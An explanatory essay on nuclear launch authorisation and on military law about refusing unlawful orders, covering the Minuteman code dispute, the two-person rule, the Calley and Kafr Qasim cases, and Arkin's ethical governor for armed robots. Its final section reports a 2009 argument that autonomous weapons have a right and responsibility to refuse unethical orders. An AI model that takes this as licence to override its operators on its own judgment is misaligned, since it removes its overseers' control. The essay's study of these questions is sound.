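The best-known dispute about launch codes concerns Minuteman, a nuclear missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons sent to NATO commands, not Minuteman. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report was ready. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense at the time, later recalled that he had personally made sure the locks were installed.

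Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later researched nuclear command, told McNamara in 2004 that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair 2004), Blair wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that no other digit had been dialed in by mistake. An eight-digit lock has 100 million possible settings, which protects only against people who don't know the right one.

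The claim drew wide press attention years later, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Part of the military's reasoning, according to the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020), was that crews must first enable the missile and then command it to launch, and that the launch command must come from two control centers using codes that are not stored there.

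Blair (2015) answered with quotations from the Air Force's own documents. According to a Minuteman manual in force in 1973, the code switches will be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That might have been only a resting position, since the 1978 manual also gives one, P7P7P7P7P7P7, which was not the unlock code. The checklists are stronger evidence. In the older one, the crew turns the enable switch without entering any code, while the 1978 version adds a step for inserting one. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, according to which the command needed to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. The code would then arrive with the launch order.

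The documents Blair quotes make it very likely that, before 1977, crews could enable their missiles without receiving a code from outside. The Air Force's denial is consistent with this only if read narrowly, for example if zeros that everybody knew did not count as a code. Blair complains that the Air Force described the later procedure to Congress as though it had applied throughout the 1970s.

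Bellovin accepts most of Blair's account but objects that it confuses two kinds of lock. A PAL is part of the weapon, whereas the Minuteman code controlled the missile that carried it. PALs were meant to keep control of weapons that allies might seize or enemies might capture, while the missile codes were meant to restrain American launch officers. If he is right, the eight zeros are not evidence of whether the PALs in Europe worked. The distinction is useful, but the department's present definition of a PAL could blur it, because it covers devices that prevent launching as well as arming.

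SAC's reason for using zeros is less certain than whether it used them. Blair says the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard interfering with a wartime order. The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, given how much the Pentagon feared that a faulty lock or procedure would stop its weapons from being used. Neither quotes a SAC document that gives the reason, but the explanation fits a wider pattern. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) endorses its finding that the perceived need for readily usable weapons overrode concern for their safety. The Air Force made a similar choice when it decided to bypass a safety switch on bombs under F-4 fighters.

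The "always" half of the rule, that weapons must work when ordered, has an advantage in such choices. Commanders can rehearse a launch and see whether a code slows it down, while the danger of a code that everyone knows stays hidden until somebody misuses it.

Even the 1977 change was partly for convenience. Blair had been warning that terrorists could seize a control center, and his 2004 essay presents the new codes as the result. According to the SAC history he later quoted, SAC also wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, which Blair connects with a plan to save money by employing fewer crews. With only one person awake, the two-person rule no longer guarded against a rogue officer, so a code from outside provided part of that protection. Sending the code inside the launch order also reduced the conflict with "always", since any crew that received a valid order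 also had the code needed to carry it out.

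## How launch crews check that a nuclear order is authentic

Minuteman crews have received the unlock code inside the launch order since 1977, so they need a way to tell a real order from a false one. The checks begin with the president and end with the officers who turn the keys. Many official details are secret, so Knight-Boyle pieces the process together from published accounts and interviews with former officials in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The officials include General Robert Kehler, who from 2011 to 2013 led Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear operations.

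### From the president to the launch crew

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase known as the football. It holds communications equipment and a "black book" of strike options that planners have prepared. The president also has a code, printed on a plastic card called the biscuit, which only proves his identity and cannot launch anything. He gives the code to a command center, most likely the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. If it is right, the staff accept that the caller is the president and therefore has the authority to order nuclear use.

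The command center turns the president's decision into an emergency action message, an encrypted order of about 150 characters. The message reportedly contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The center can send it within a minute of hearing the decision. The message is too short to include the president's reasons or the intelligence behind them.

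Launch crews receive the order seconds later. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, former missile officers describe copying down the message and going to a red safe with two locks. Neither officer knew the other's combination, so neither could open the safe alone. The safe held the launch keys and the documents for decoding the message. Crews today also have a sealed authenticator, a card with codes that they compare with those in the message to check that the order is authentic.

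The crew then enters the number of the strike plan, which directs the missiles to their targets, and unlocks the missiles with the codes in the message. At the set time both officers turn their keys together, which shows that two people are willing to carry out the order. Minuteman missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine needs about 15 minutes, and its captain and executive officer must first take a firing key from a safe. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

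*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that Strategic Command released under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid message and do everything necessary to "commit a nuclear weapon when directed". It sets out timed steps for transmission, receipt, decoding, validation, authentication, verification and the unlocking of permissive action links, none of which is a check on legality. A crew that missed the time limit because it was debating the law would presumably count as a failure.

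The instruction does not mention a legal check, but it covers testing, so another document might give crews one. Kehler's experience makes that unlikely. He told senators in 2017 that when he served in a launch control center he "had no way to know" whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him.

### The two-person rule and shared error

The two keys and two locks apply the two-person rule to launching. The rule's value depends on how likely the two people are to fail together.

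If two officers would each misuse a weapon with probability 0.001 and they act independently, the chance that both would do so is one in a million, as with a weapon's two safety subsystems. If there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they conspire or make the same mistake, the total is about 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101, or roughly one in 9,900, and collusion and shared error account for 99 percent of that risk.

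More reliable officers would hardly change this result. If each were ten times as reliable, the chance of two independent failures would fall to one in 100 million, but the total chance of both failing would still be about one in 10,000. Before certifying someone for nuclear duty, the Department of Defense requires a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a file review and an interview, and it repeats the evaluation periodically. This screening may catch someone likely to conspire, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes that two people share because they had the same training or received the same wrong information.

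A shared error of this kind occurred in August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Airmen were supposed to send cruise missiles without nuclear warheads to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, but they mistakenly loaded six missiles that still had their warheads onto a B-52 bomber, and its crew flew them to Barksdale. Several groups handled the missiles in turn and should have checked for warheads, but they believed the missiles were unarmed and skipped the checks or did not complete them. About a day and a half passed before anyone discovered the mistake. The airmen were moving weapons, not answering a launch order, but the episode shows that more checkers do not always make a procedure safer, because another person with the same belief would probably have let the missiles through too.

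The rule also works only if people follow it. According to Blair, Minuteman crews broke the rule by napping on alert long before the Air Force allowed naps, and the Air Force "turned a blind eye".

No single officer can launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order a launch, as Senator Tom Udall pointed out in *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a transcript of the 2017 hearing published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2019). Udall asked whether someone else, such as the vice president, should have to agree to a first strike. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief, doubted that it would be wise to dilute the president's authority as commander in chief this way. He expected any president to consult senior advisers anyway, but the law does not require it.

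### Five crews, two votes

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers each. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two crews' votes are enough. One crew therefore can't launch on its own, but the squadron can still launch if an attack has destroyed three of the control centers or if three crews refuse.

Suppose each crew refuses independently with probability q. The launch fails only if at least four of the five crews refuse, which has probability 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵. If q is 0.1, this is 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00046, or about 0.05 percent.

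| Chance that each crew refuses | Chance that refusals stop the launch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 90% | 92% |

Refusals are therefore likely to stop the launch only if most crews are unwilling. The chance of stopping it rises a little if the 10 percent applies to each officer, because both officers must turn their keys for the crew to vote. A crew would then fail to vote 19 percent of the time, and the launch would fail about 0.55 percent of the time.

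Individuals have more power to stop a launch on a submarine. Knight-Boyle reports that four people must take part: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one would refuse (1 − 0.9⁴).

Real refusals might not be independent. If every crew had heard that the president had suffered a breakdown, several might refuse together, and the launch would be more likely to fail than the table shows. They would still be acting on what they had heard about the president, not on knowledge of the strike. At a given refusal rate, crews would also stop lawful orders as often as unlawful ones, so a voting rule that gave refusals more weight would weaken the "always" half of the always/never rule.

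### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown helicopters in Vietnam to rescue the wounded, was training to become a Minuteman launch officer. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, an article on a history website, he approached his teacher after class and asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that checks and balances existed to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

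The Air Force removed Hering from the class. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), written by an admirer who dedicated a book to him, describes what followed. Hering told an Air Force Board of Inquiry that his oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed to know how to recognize one. The Air Force maintained that this was beyond his "need to know". He replied in an interview that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". An Air Force panel recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He became a long-haul truck driver. Decades later he told Slate's writer that he would ask the question again, though he wondered whether he had been "a good match" for the job.

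Hering was asking about both the president's sanity and the lawfulness of the order, and neither guarantees the other. The sealed authenticator shows only that the order came through the proper channel, which Hering had not disputed.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, came closest to an official answer at the 2017 hearing. He said that orders from a competent authority that come through the chain of command are presumed legal, and that an order to launch a nuclear weapon would get a lot of attention, including from legal advisers. McKeon said that the system is meant to protect a 23-year-old lieutenant in a launch control center from "having to make that grave decision", which belongs to four-star officers and the secretary of defense. Kehler (2017) said in his written testimony, *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, that crews must have "complete confidence" that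 others have applied the highest legal standards, from the choice of targets to the president's command.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because crews lack the facts to judge a strike, and an enemy who expected them to argue about it might doubt that the United States would retaliate. Senator Marco Rubio warned the hearing about "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. But the presumption is only as reliable as the legal work done before the order reaches the crew. Hering was asking what that work consisted of, and the Air Force declined to tell him.

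### Legal review before the order

Much of the legal work happens long before a crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turn this guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then select targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check that the resulting options comply with the law of war. The approved options go into the black book, and Strategic Command keeps them up to date. If Russia dismantled some missile silos, for example, planners would remove those targets.

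The president can choose a strike that is not in the book of prepared options. Planners can draw up a small one fairly quickly during a crisis, and lawyers at Strategic Command, the Joint Staff and the office of the secretary of defense would review it before it reached him. Their review would be faster than for a prepared option, but Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the same legal standards would apply.

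Early review works well for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a silo is a military target or how many people live near it. It works less well for proportionality, because the expected military advantage depends on what is happening when the president gives the order. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that an option that killed 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million American civilians, but that someone would have to demonstrate to the lawyer that it would do so. His reading is open to dispute, because the rule weighs civilian deaths against a "concrete and direct military advantage", and saving one's own civilians may not count as one.

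Even if his reading is right, the same option could be lawful in one situation and unlawful in another. If the president chose it when no attack was under way or expected, the targets and the Russian deaths would be the same, but the strike would lose its justification because it would save no American lives. The crew would receive a valid message with the same plan number in both cases. This is the warehouse problem on a far larger scale, and the earlier review cannot solve it because the lawyers approved the option for circumstances that may not exist when the president uses it.

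A review of targets also does not settle whether the president may start the war. McKeon argued that a first strike on a country such as North Korea, when no attack had occurred or was imminent, would be war in the constitutional sense and would need authorization from Congress. Kehler agreed that deciding whether an order is lawful includes considering this kind of legal authority. Feaver thought officers might find the authority in the president's own powers as commander in chief.

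### What General Kehler would have asked

Someone must therefore judge the order when the president gives it. How feasible that is depends largely on who starts the conversation. Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military.

The military would wake the president after its sensors detected what looked like an attack, and Knight-Boyle cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Kehler said that the military would then work from a "playbook" that lawyers had already reviewed for legality. The commanders who might object to an order would be the same people who had warned the president and briefed him on his options.

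If the president contacts the military first, there is more time. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking his operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would also have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have wanted to talk to the president before going further. He recommends telling the president that "we need more information" instead of simply saying no.

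These questions are sensible but come from the government's published policy on nuclear use and only approximate the legal test. Even in extreme circumstances, a strike can kill far too many civilians for the military advantage it offers. When Senator Todd Young asked what legal standard an officer should apply, Kehler said he could not describe it off the top of his head. McKeon said he knew of no strict standard. Both expected experienced commanders to reach a judgment with their legal advisers.

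Kehler said he could have refused. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether he would have disobeyed the president if a first strike failed the test of proportionality, and he said yes. Senator Ron Johnson then asked about an order that had skipped the usual process. Kehler said he would have told the president, "I have a question about this" and "I am not ready to proceed". When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

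McKeon suggested that the president could tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to proceed and, if the commander still refused, could replace either of them. He called this "a real constitutional crisis". One officer's refusal would therefore delay the order, which might be enough to stop an impulsive order but not a determined president.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials reportedly tried twice to add a check of their own. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger was alarmed by President Richard Nixon's behavior during the Watergate scandal. According to Knight-Boyle, he told military officials to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a nuclear launch order. Slate describes a milder instruction, to double-check any "unusual orders" with Schlesinger. A requirement for approval would have given Schlesinger a veto, whereas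 a double-check might only have told him what was happening.

In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was concerned about Trump's behavior, particularly after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack, and told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from the president.

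Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had a secure legal basis for a veto. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow their instructions, and that the two men might have been unable to stop a launch even if someone had called them. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Milley advised the president but was not in the chain of command. Knight-Boyle also quotes the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman on the danger of relying on military disobedience "without clear legal backing". Betts and Waxman propose a formal certification of nuclear orders instead.

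Both episodes were about the president's state of mind. As Knight-Boyle and Slate report them, the instructions told officers whom to call but not how to decide whether a strike was lawful. The instructions could have brought in someone able to make that judgment, but only if the officer who took the president's call had chosen to delay the order.

### The last point at which anyone can judge legality

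Knight-Boyle concludes that only the officers at the command center that takes the president's call, and probably the head of Strategic Command, are in a position to refuse an unlawful order. They know what the warning sensors show, can ask the president for his reasons, and can consult lawyers. Once they send the emergency action message, the remaining checks are for whether the order is authentic, and no one further down has the information needed to judge whether it is legal.

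How well this works depends on who is on the call. The commander might not be reachable in an emergency, and the president can ignore any adviser who can be reached. The decision could then fall to the senior officer on duty at the command center, who can send the message within a minute. Kehler considers it "implausible" that officers there would simply carry out an illegal order, though he concedes it is theoretically possible.

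Greg Weaver worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war than about one who orders a strike on a quiet day. An order on a quiet day would alarm everyone who heard it. In a war, officers would expect orders to attack and have less time for questions, and the president could more easily claim that a nuclear strike was lawful.

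## What the law asks of a soldier given an unlawful order

When Major Hering asked how he could recognize an unlawful launch order, the Air Force told him he did not need to know. Military law provides at least a partial answer. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that would be obviously illegal to a person of ordinary understanding. Soldiers are expected to obey most other orders, and courts settle disputes about their legality.

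### Lieutenant Calley's defense

The best-known American case on unlawful orders comes from the Vietnam War. On March 16, 1968, Lieutenant William Calley led his platoon into the village of My Lai 4. Intelligence reports had predicted a veteran enemy battalion and no civilians. The soldiers met no hostile fire and found only unarmed, unresisting people, whom they gathered into groups. Calley and Private Paul Meadlo shot a group of 30 to 40 at one collection point, then opened fire on a larger group in an irrigation ditch. An Army court-martial found Calley guilty of premeditated murder in March 1971. The U.S. Court of Military Appeals, in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), upheld his conviction for murdering 22 people and for assaulting a small child with intent to murder.

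Calley's main defense was that he had followed orders. He testified that his commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told the company the day before to kill every living thing in the village. He also said that Medina had ordered him by radio during the operation to "waste" the villagers, who were slowing the platoon down. Medina denied giving either order. He testified that he had told the men to burn the huts, kill the livestock and destroy the crops, and that when someone asked about women and children he had said not to kill them. Other witnesses gave some support to each version. The guilty verdict does not establish whether Medina gave the orders, because the panel could have convicted Calley either way.

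At Calley's trial, the judge told the panel that a soldier is "a reasoning agent, obliged to respond, not as a machine ...". He also told them that any order to kill unresisting people in the custody of American troops was illegal, even if they had helped the enemy earlier. If Calley might have received such an order, the panel had to decide whether he actually knew it was unlawful. If the prosecution had not proved that he knew, the panel had to decide whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances. Proof of either point beyond reasonable doubt would defeat the defense of obedience to orders.

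Calley's lawyers argued that this standard was unfair to soldiers of below-average understanding, who might face punishment whether they obeyed or refused. They wanted the panel to ask whether a person of "the commonest understanding", a phrase from the 1867 federal case *McCall v. McDowell*, would see that the order was illegal. Judge Quinn, who wrote the lead opinion, thought the difference in wording could not have mattered, because an order to kill infants and unarmed civilians was so plainly illegal. Judge Duncan agreed with the result but conceded that any objective test could be unjust to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience".

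Chief Judge Darden dissented. He would have required the panel to find that almost every member of the armed forces would have recognized at once that the order was illegal, and that Calley should have recognized it given his age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. Darden refused to assume that a panel with those instructions would still have convicted Calley. His test would protect more soldiers who honestly fail to see that an order is criminal, but it would also excuse more wrongful compliance.

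At the ditch, Private James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples refused to hand his machine gun to Calley. Their refusals are good evidence that a soldier did not need legal training to recognize the crime, but they did not prevent it, because Calley and Meadlo did the shooting themselves.

In *Calley v. Callaway* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia ruled for Calley when he challenged his detention. A higher court reversed that ruling in 1975, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1976, according to the citations in the ICRC's *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*. The International Crimes Database's *United States v. William L. Calley Jr* records an original sentence of life in prison and several reductions. His sentence stood at 20 years by the 1973 appeal.

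### The black flag at Kafr Qasim

An Israeli military court had considered a similar defense a decade before My Lai. In 1956, hours before the Sinai War began, the army moved the start of a nightly curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border from 9 p.m. to 5 p.m. The residents were Israeli citizens, and some were returning from work unaware of the change. A Border Police unit shot and killed 49 people in the village of Kafr Qasim.

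Bilsky's *Kufr Qassem* recounts Major Melinki's testimony that he asked Colonel Shadmi in advance what should happen to a civilian who came home without knowing about the curfew. Shadmi replied that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". Soldiers are supposed to ask such questions, and Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* describes an obligation on Australian soldiers to seek clarification of ambiguous orders. On Melinki's account, though, Shadmi's answer made the order worse, because it removed any reading under which his men could spare people who had broken the curfew unknowingly.

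A commission of inquiry sent the unit's commander and ten soldiers to a court-martial, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sealed Court Transcripts of Kafr Qasim Massacre Trial Revealed after 66 Years*. Judge Benjamin Halevi wrote that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order should fly "like a black flag" above it. The order had to be clearly criminal on its face, its unlawfulness "piercing the eye and revolting the heart", not just illegal in a way that only legal experts could detect. The study *Black flag at a crossroads* credits the trial with establishing the doctrine of manifestly unlawful orders in Israeli military law. Bilsky reports that the convicted men received pardons and that the defense establishment promoted them.

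The black flag passage describes illegality that is both obvious and revolting. In *Missing in Action*, Bassok (2016) argues that courts and scholars have conflated two tests that can give different answers. Under the first, a soldier must refuse an order if he can work out by reasoning that it is clearly illegal. Under the second, he must refuse if the order would morally repel a reasonable soldier. Suppose a soldier is ordered to drive ten miles per hour over the speed limit to get back to base for a routine activity. He must refuse under the first test because the order is clearly illegal, but not under the second, because it would not repel a reasonable soldier.

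Bassok's more serious example is the Israeli army's "early warning procedure", in which soldiers asked a Palestinian resident to approach a neighbor's house and tell a suspected terrorist inside to come out. Military lawyers and the attorney general had approved the practice, and the army used it hundreds of times between 2002 and 2005, until the Israeli Supreme Court ruled it illegal. A soldier who reasoned about its legality would have had to accept the lawyers' opinion, but one who was appalled at the risk to the neighbor might have refused, and the court's later ruling would have supported him.

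The example shows that revulsion can detect something that legal review missed, but not that revulsion is more reliable. Lawful attacks can also kill civilians and appall the people who carry them out. At My Lai, Meadlo could see the people in front of him and fired anyway. The 1867 American opinion that supplied the phrase "the commonest understanding" also described an order so atrocious that a person "can instinctively feel" that nobody ought to obey it.

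### Present rules on refusing and obeying

Most legal systems now take a middle position, in which superior orders excuse some unlawful acts but not manifestly unlawful ones. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows the defense only if three conditions hold:

- the subordinate had a legal obligation to obey
- he did not know that the order was unlawful
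- the order was not manifestly unlawful

The article adds that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

Grimal and Pollard treat the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders as part of customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than through a treaty. Scholars agree less about orders that are unlawful but not manifestly so. Bassok cites Paola Gaeta, who argues that customary law never accepts obedience as a defense to an international crime, and Mark Osiel, who considers the law unsettled.

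The ICRC sets a stricter standard in a teaching text for soldiers. A soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty of a war crime if he knew of the circumstances that made it unlawful, or could reasonably have been expected to know of them. Because guilt depends on knowledge of the facts, a launch crew that had no way of learning what its missile would hit would not be guilty, but a soldier who knew the facts could not defend himself by saying that he had misunderstood the law.

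National rules also vary. According to Grimal and Pollard, a soldier in the United States may disobey an order only if the act is clearly unlawful, while in Germany an order must also be compatible with human dignity and useful for service. Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act of 1982 excuses a person who obeyed an unlawful order if they did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro reads the Australian duty as depending on rank, experience and whether there is an emergency, which makes it closer to Darden's dissent than to the standard used to convict Calley.

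Whether a soldier must refuse an order and whether having obeyed it is a defense are separate questions, and for many doubtful orders the answer to one does not settle the other. The possibilities under the American rules are roughly as follows.

| A court would find the order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| lawful | He has done his duty. | He is guilty of disobedience, even if he sincerely thought the order unlawful. |
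| unlawful, but not obviously | He has a defense, unless he knew that the order was unlawful. | He is not guilty of disobeying a lawful order, but he had to risk a trial to establish that. |
| manifestly unlawful | He is liable for the crime. | He has done what the law required. |

A soldier who is unsure which of the first two rows applies is legally safer if he obeys. American courts reinforce this by inferring that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and by putting the burden of rebutting that inference on the accused. For doubtful orders, the law allows some obedience to unlawful orders in order to avoid refusals of lawful ones.

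### Specialist New and the blue beret

A soldier who refuses an order because of his own reading of the law can be punished, as Michael New was. New was an Army medic whose battalion was ordered in 1995 to join a United Nations peacekeeping force in Macedonia. The soldiers had to add UN items to their American uniforms, including a shoulder patch and a blue beret or cap. New's commanders told him to research the UN and suggested that he put his position in writing. He wrote that he could not assess the order's legality because he did not "understand the legal basis" for it. His superiors discussed his doubts with him, and the battalion commander briefed the unit on the mission's legality. New came to formation in an unaltered uniform, turned down a second chance to comply, and received a bad-conduct discharge.

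New argued that the insignia broke Army uniform rules by transferring his allegiance to the UN. He also argued that the deployment was illegal because President Clinton had misrepresented it to Congress and had not complied with the statute on American participation in UN forces. The trial judge ruled that the uniform order was lawful and told the panel so. New appealed, claiming that the panel should have decided whether the order was lawful.

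In *United States v. Michael G. New* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld New's conviction and held that the lawfulness of an order is a question of law for the judge. One reason was consistency, since different panels could reach different verdicts on the same order and no higher court could review an acquittal. Judge Sullivan agreed that New was guilty but thought lawfulness was an element of the offense, which the panel should have had to find proved. The court later applied the majority's rule in *Deisher*.

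The court rejected New's arguments because they would substitute his personal judgment of legality for that of his superiors and the government. It held that a soldier may not disobey an order merely because he believes it to be palpably illegal. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's teaching text, under which soldiers must refuse a command they believe to be unlawful. An American soldier who follows that advice is protected only if a judge later agrees that the order was unlawful.

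The law therefore requires a soldier to reject an obvious crime on the spot and lets a court settle less obvious questions afterwards. The usual justification is practical. The judge in *McCall v. McDowell* feared that an army whose members could all question the legality of orders would become "a debating school". The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a deeper account of the same idea, which Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* applies to soldiers. On this account, an order both adds a reason for acting and excludes other reasons from consideration, so a soldier who reweighs the merits of each order is no longer treating it as an order.

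The second stage has a serious gap, because courts do not settle every question that a soldier has to leave to them. The judge in New's case declined to rule on whether the deployment was constitutional, and the appeals court agreed that this was a political question for the president and Congress. Courts also rule only after the event. The delay did little harm in a dispute about a beret, but a court can only punish a killing that has already happened.

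### The prisoner and the farmhouse

A former military lawyer, writing in the Deccan Herald, compares two orders of a kind he says American forces faced in Iraq. In the first, an infantry platoon leader has captured a man he believes is behind a series of suicide bombings. The platoon leader's company commander arrives and tells him to kill the prisoner. In the second, troops on the ground ask an F-16 pilot to bomb a farmhouse where they say insurgents are hiding. The pilot has never seen the insurgents and asks whether civilians are present. The pilot is told that he is cleared to engage and that a military lawyer is in the operations center.

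The columnist, who often approved strikes like the pilot's, concludes that the platoon leader should refuse and the pilot should drop the bomb. The orders differ most in how much their lawfulness depends on facts that the recipient does not have. The platoon leader knows that the man is a prisoner and is not resisting, and nothing in an intelligence file could make it lawful to shoot him. The court in *Calley* reasoned the same way. It accepted for the sake of argument that Calley took the villagers for enemies, and still held that killing people under guard was murder. The pilot, like the launcher at the warehouse, cannot tell from the order whether the strike is lawful.

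This suggests a more precise reading of "manifestly unlawful", in which the soldier already knows enough to condemn the order and no fact he might plausibly be missing would make it lawful. Such orders are the easiest for a soldier to judge, and probably for a machine as well. This reading also explains why the test gives so little protection against a bad airstrike, since a pilot can nearly always suppose that someone else has information that justifies it.

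Experienced people can disagree widely about such a case, as they did over an Israeli airstrike in Gaza on May 9, 2023. The strike killed three senior members of the armed group Islamic Jihad and ten civilians, three of them children. The article in Just Security describes the argument. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, wrote that black flags flew over the order, because commanders did not deny knowing that about ten civilians would die. Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, replied that pilots do not know all the considerations behind a strike and may rely on a chain of command that includes legal review. He thought a pilot would feel a true black flag in his conscience without having to look for it.

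Goren is right that a pilot cannot redo the legal analysis in the cockpit, but his confidence in conscience is harder to accept. The article points out that pilots who routinely rely on lawyers may lose the habit of noticing when an order is unlawful, especially if they never see the people they kill. The analyst supplies information, the lawyer approves a plan and the pilot releases a weapon, so each can regard his own part as harmless. The article also compares soldiers to autonomous weapons, because soldiers may not reconsider the merits of every order. But soldiers can still feel revulsion, which the weapons cannot. If the black flag test requires revulsion, a machine could apply only half of it.

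### The boat strikes and the lawmakers' video

The American strikes that began in September 2025 on boats suspected of carrying drugs divided lawyers inside and outside the government. The Justice Department wrote a classified memorandum justifying the strikes. According to the account quoted in the Deccan Herald column, the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for operations in South America, disagreed, and more senior officials overruled him. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command, had reportedly raised concerns too, and in October he decided to step down.

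The columnist considers the campaign "almost certainly illegal" but does not think pilots and sailors should refuse to take part for that reason. They would need to know, for example, whether the laws used to label drug gangs as terrorists also authorize force. He holds the president and his senior advisers responsible for starting the conflict. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former Justice Department official, has called the memorandum a "golden shield" against prosecution for subordinates who stay within its guidance.

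This result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the test. If the government's lawyers reached opposite conclusions, the illegality of the campaign was hardly obvious to a drone operator, even if the critics were right. The operator's position changes when the operator can see what makes a strike unlawful. The columnist argues that service members who see children on board, or clear signs that a boat carries no drugs, may have to hold their fire. No legal opinion from Washington can permit them to shoot prisoners or people they know to be civilians without any military justification.

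In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, released a video telling service members that they do not have to follow illegal orders. President Trump called it "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" A columnist who had given legal briefings to thousands of soldiers dismisses that charge, because the video repeated what he had taught them. He had gone further than the video and told them that they must refuse an order to violate any clear requirement of the law.

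His own complaint was that the video did not explain which orders are illegal. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who organized it, said that active-duty soldiers had been asking her about their legal obligations, and the columnist had heard from several in "profound legal confusion". Both have strong views on the strikes, and their reports don't show how common the confusion was. Widespread confusion would not be surprising, since the soldiers were asking about orders on which the government's own lawyers had disagreed.

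## The ethical governor, a robot design that withholds unlawful fire

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would hold an armed robot to the same laws of war as a soldier. Its central component, the ethical governor, checks each attack the robot is about to carry out and blocks any that breaks its rules. The governor is an early and detailed design for a machine that tests the content of an attack.

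The Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier defense grants. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project had been "a hard sell". His 117-page design report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, came out in 2007. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes its conclusion that these first steps are "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Reports on a prototype followed in 2009. One of them, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), asks whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answers with "an unequivocal yes".

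### Between the decision and the weapon

The robot's ordinary control software proposes actions, such as firing a missile. The governor sits between that software and the hardware that releases the weapon. If a proposed attack breaks a rule, the governor cancels the attack and reports the broken rule to the operator and the robot's planning software. Arkin took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within set limits.

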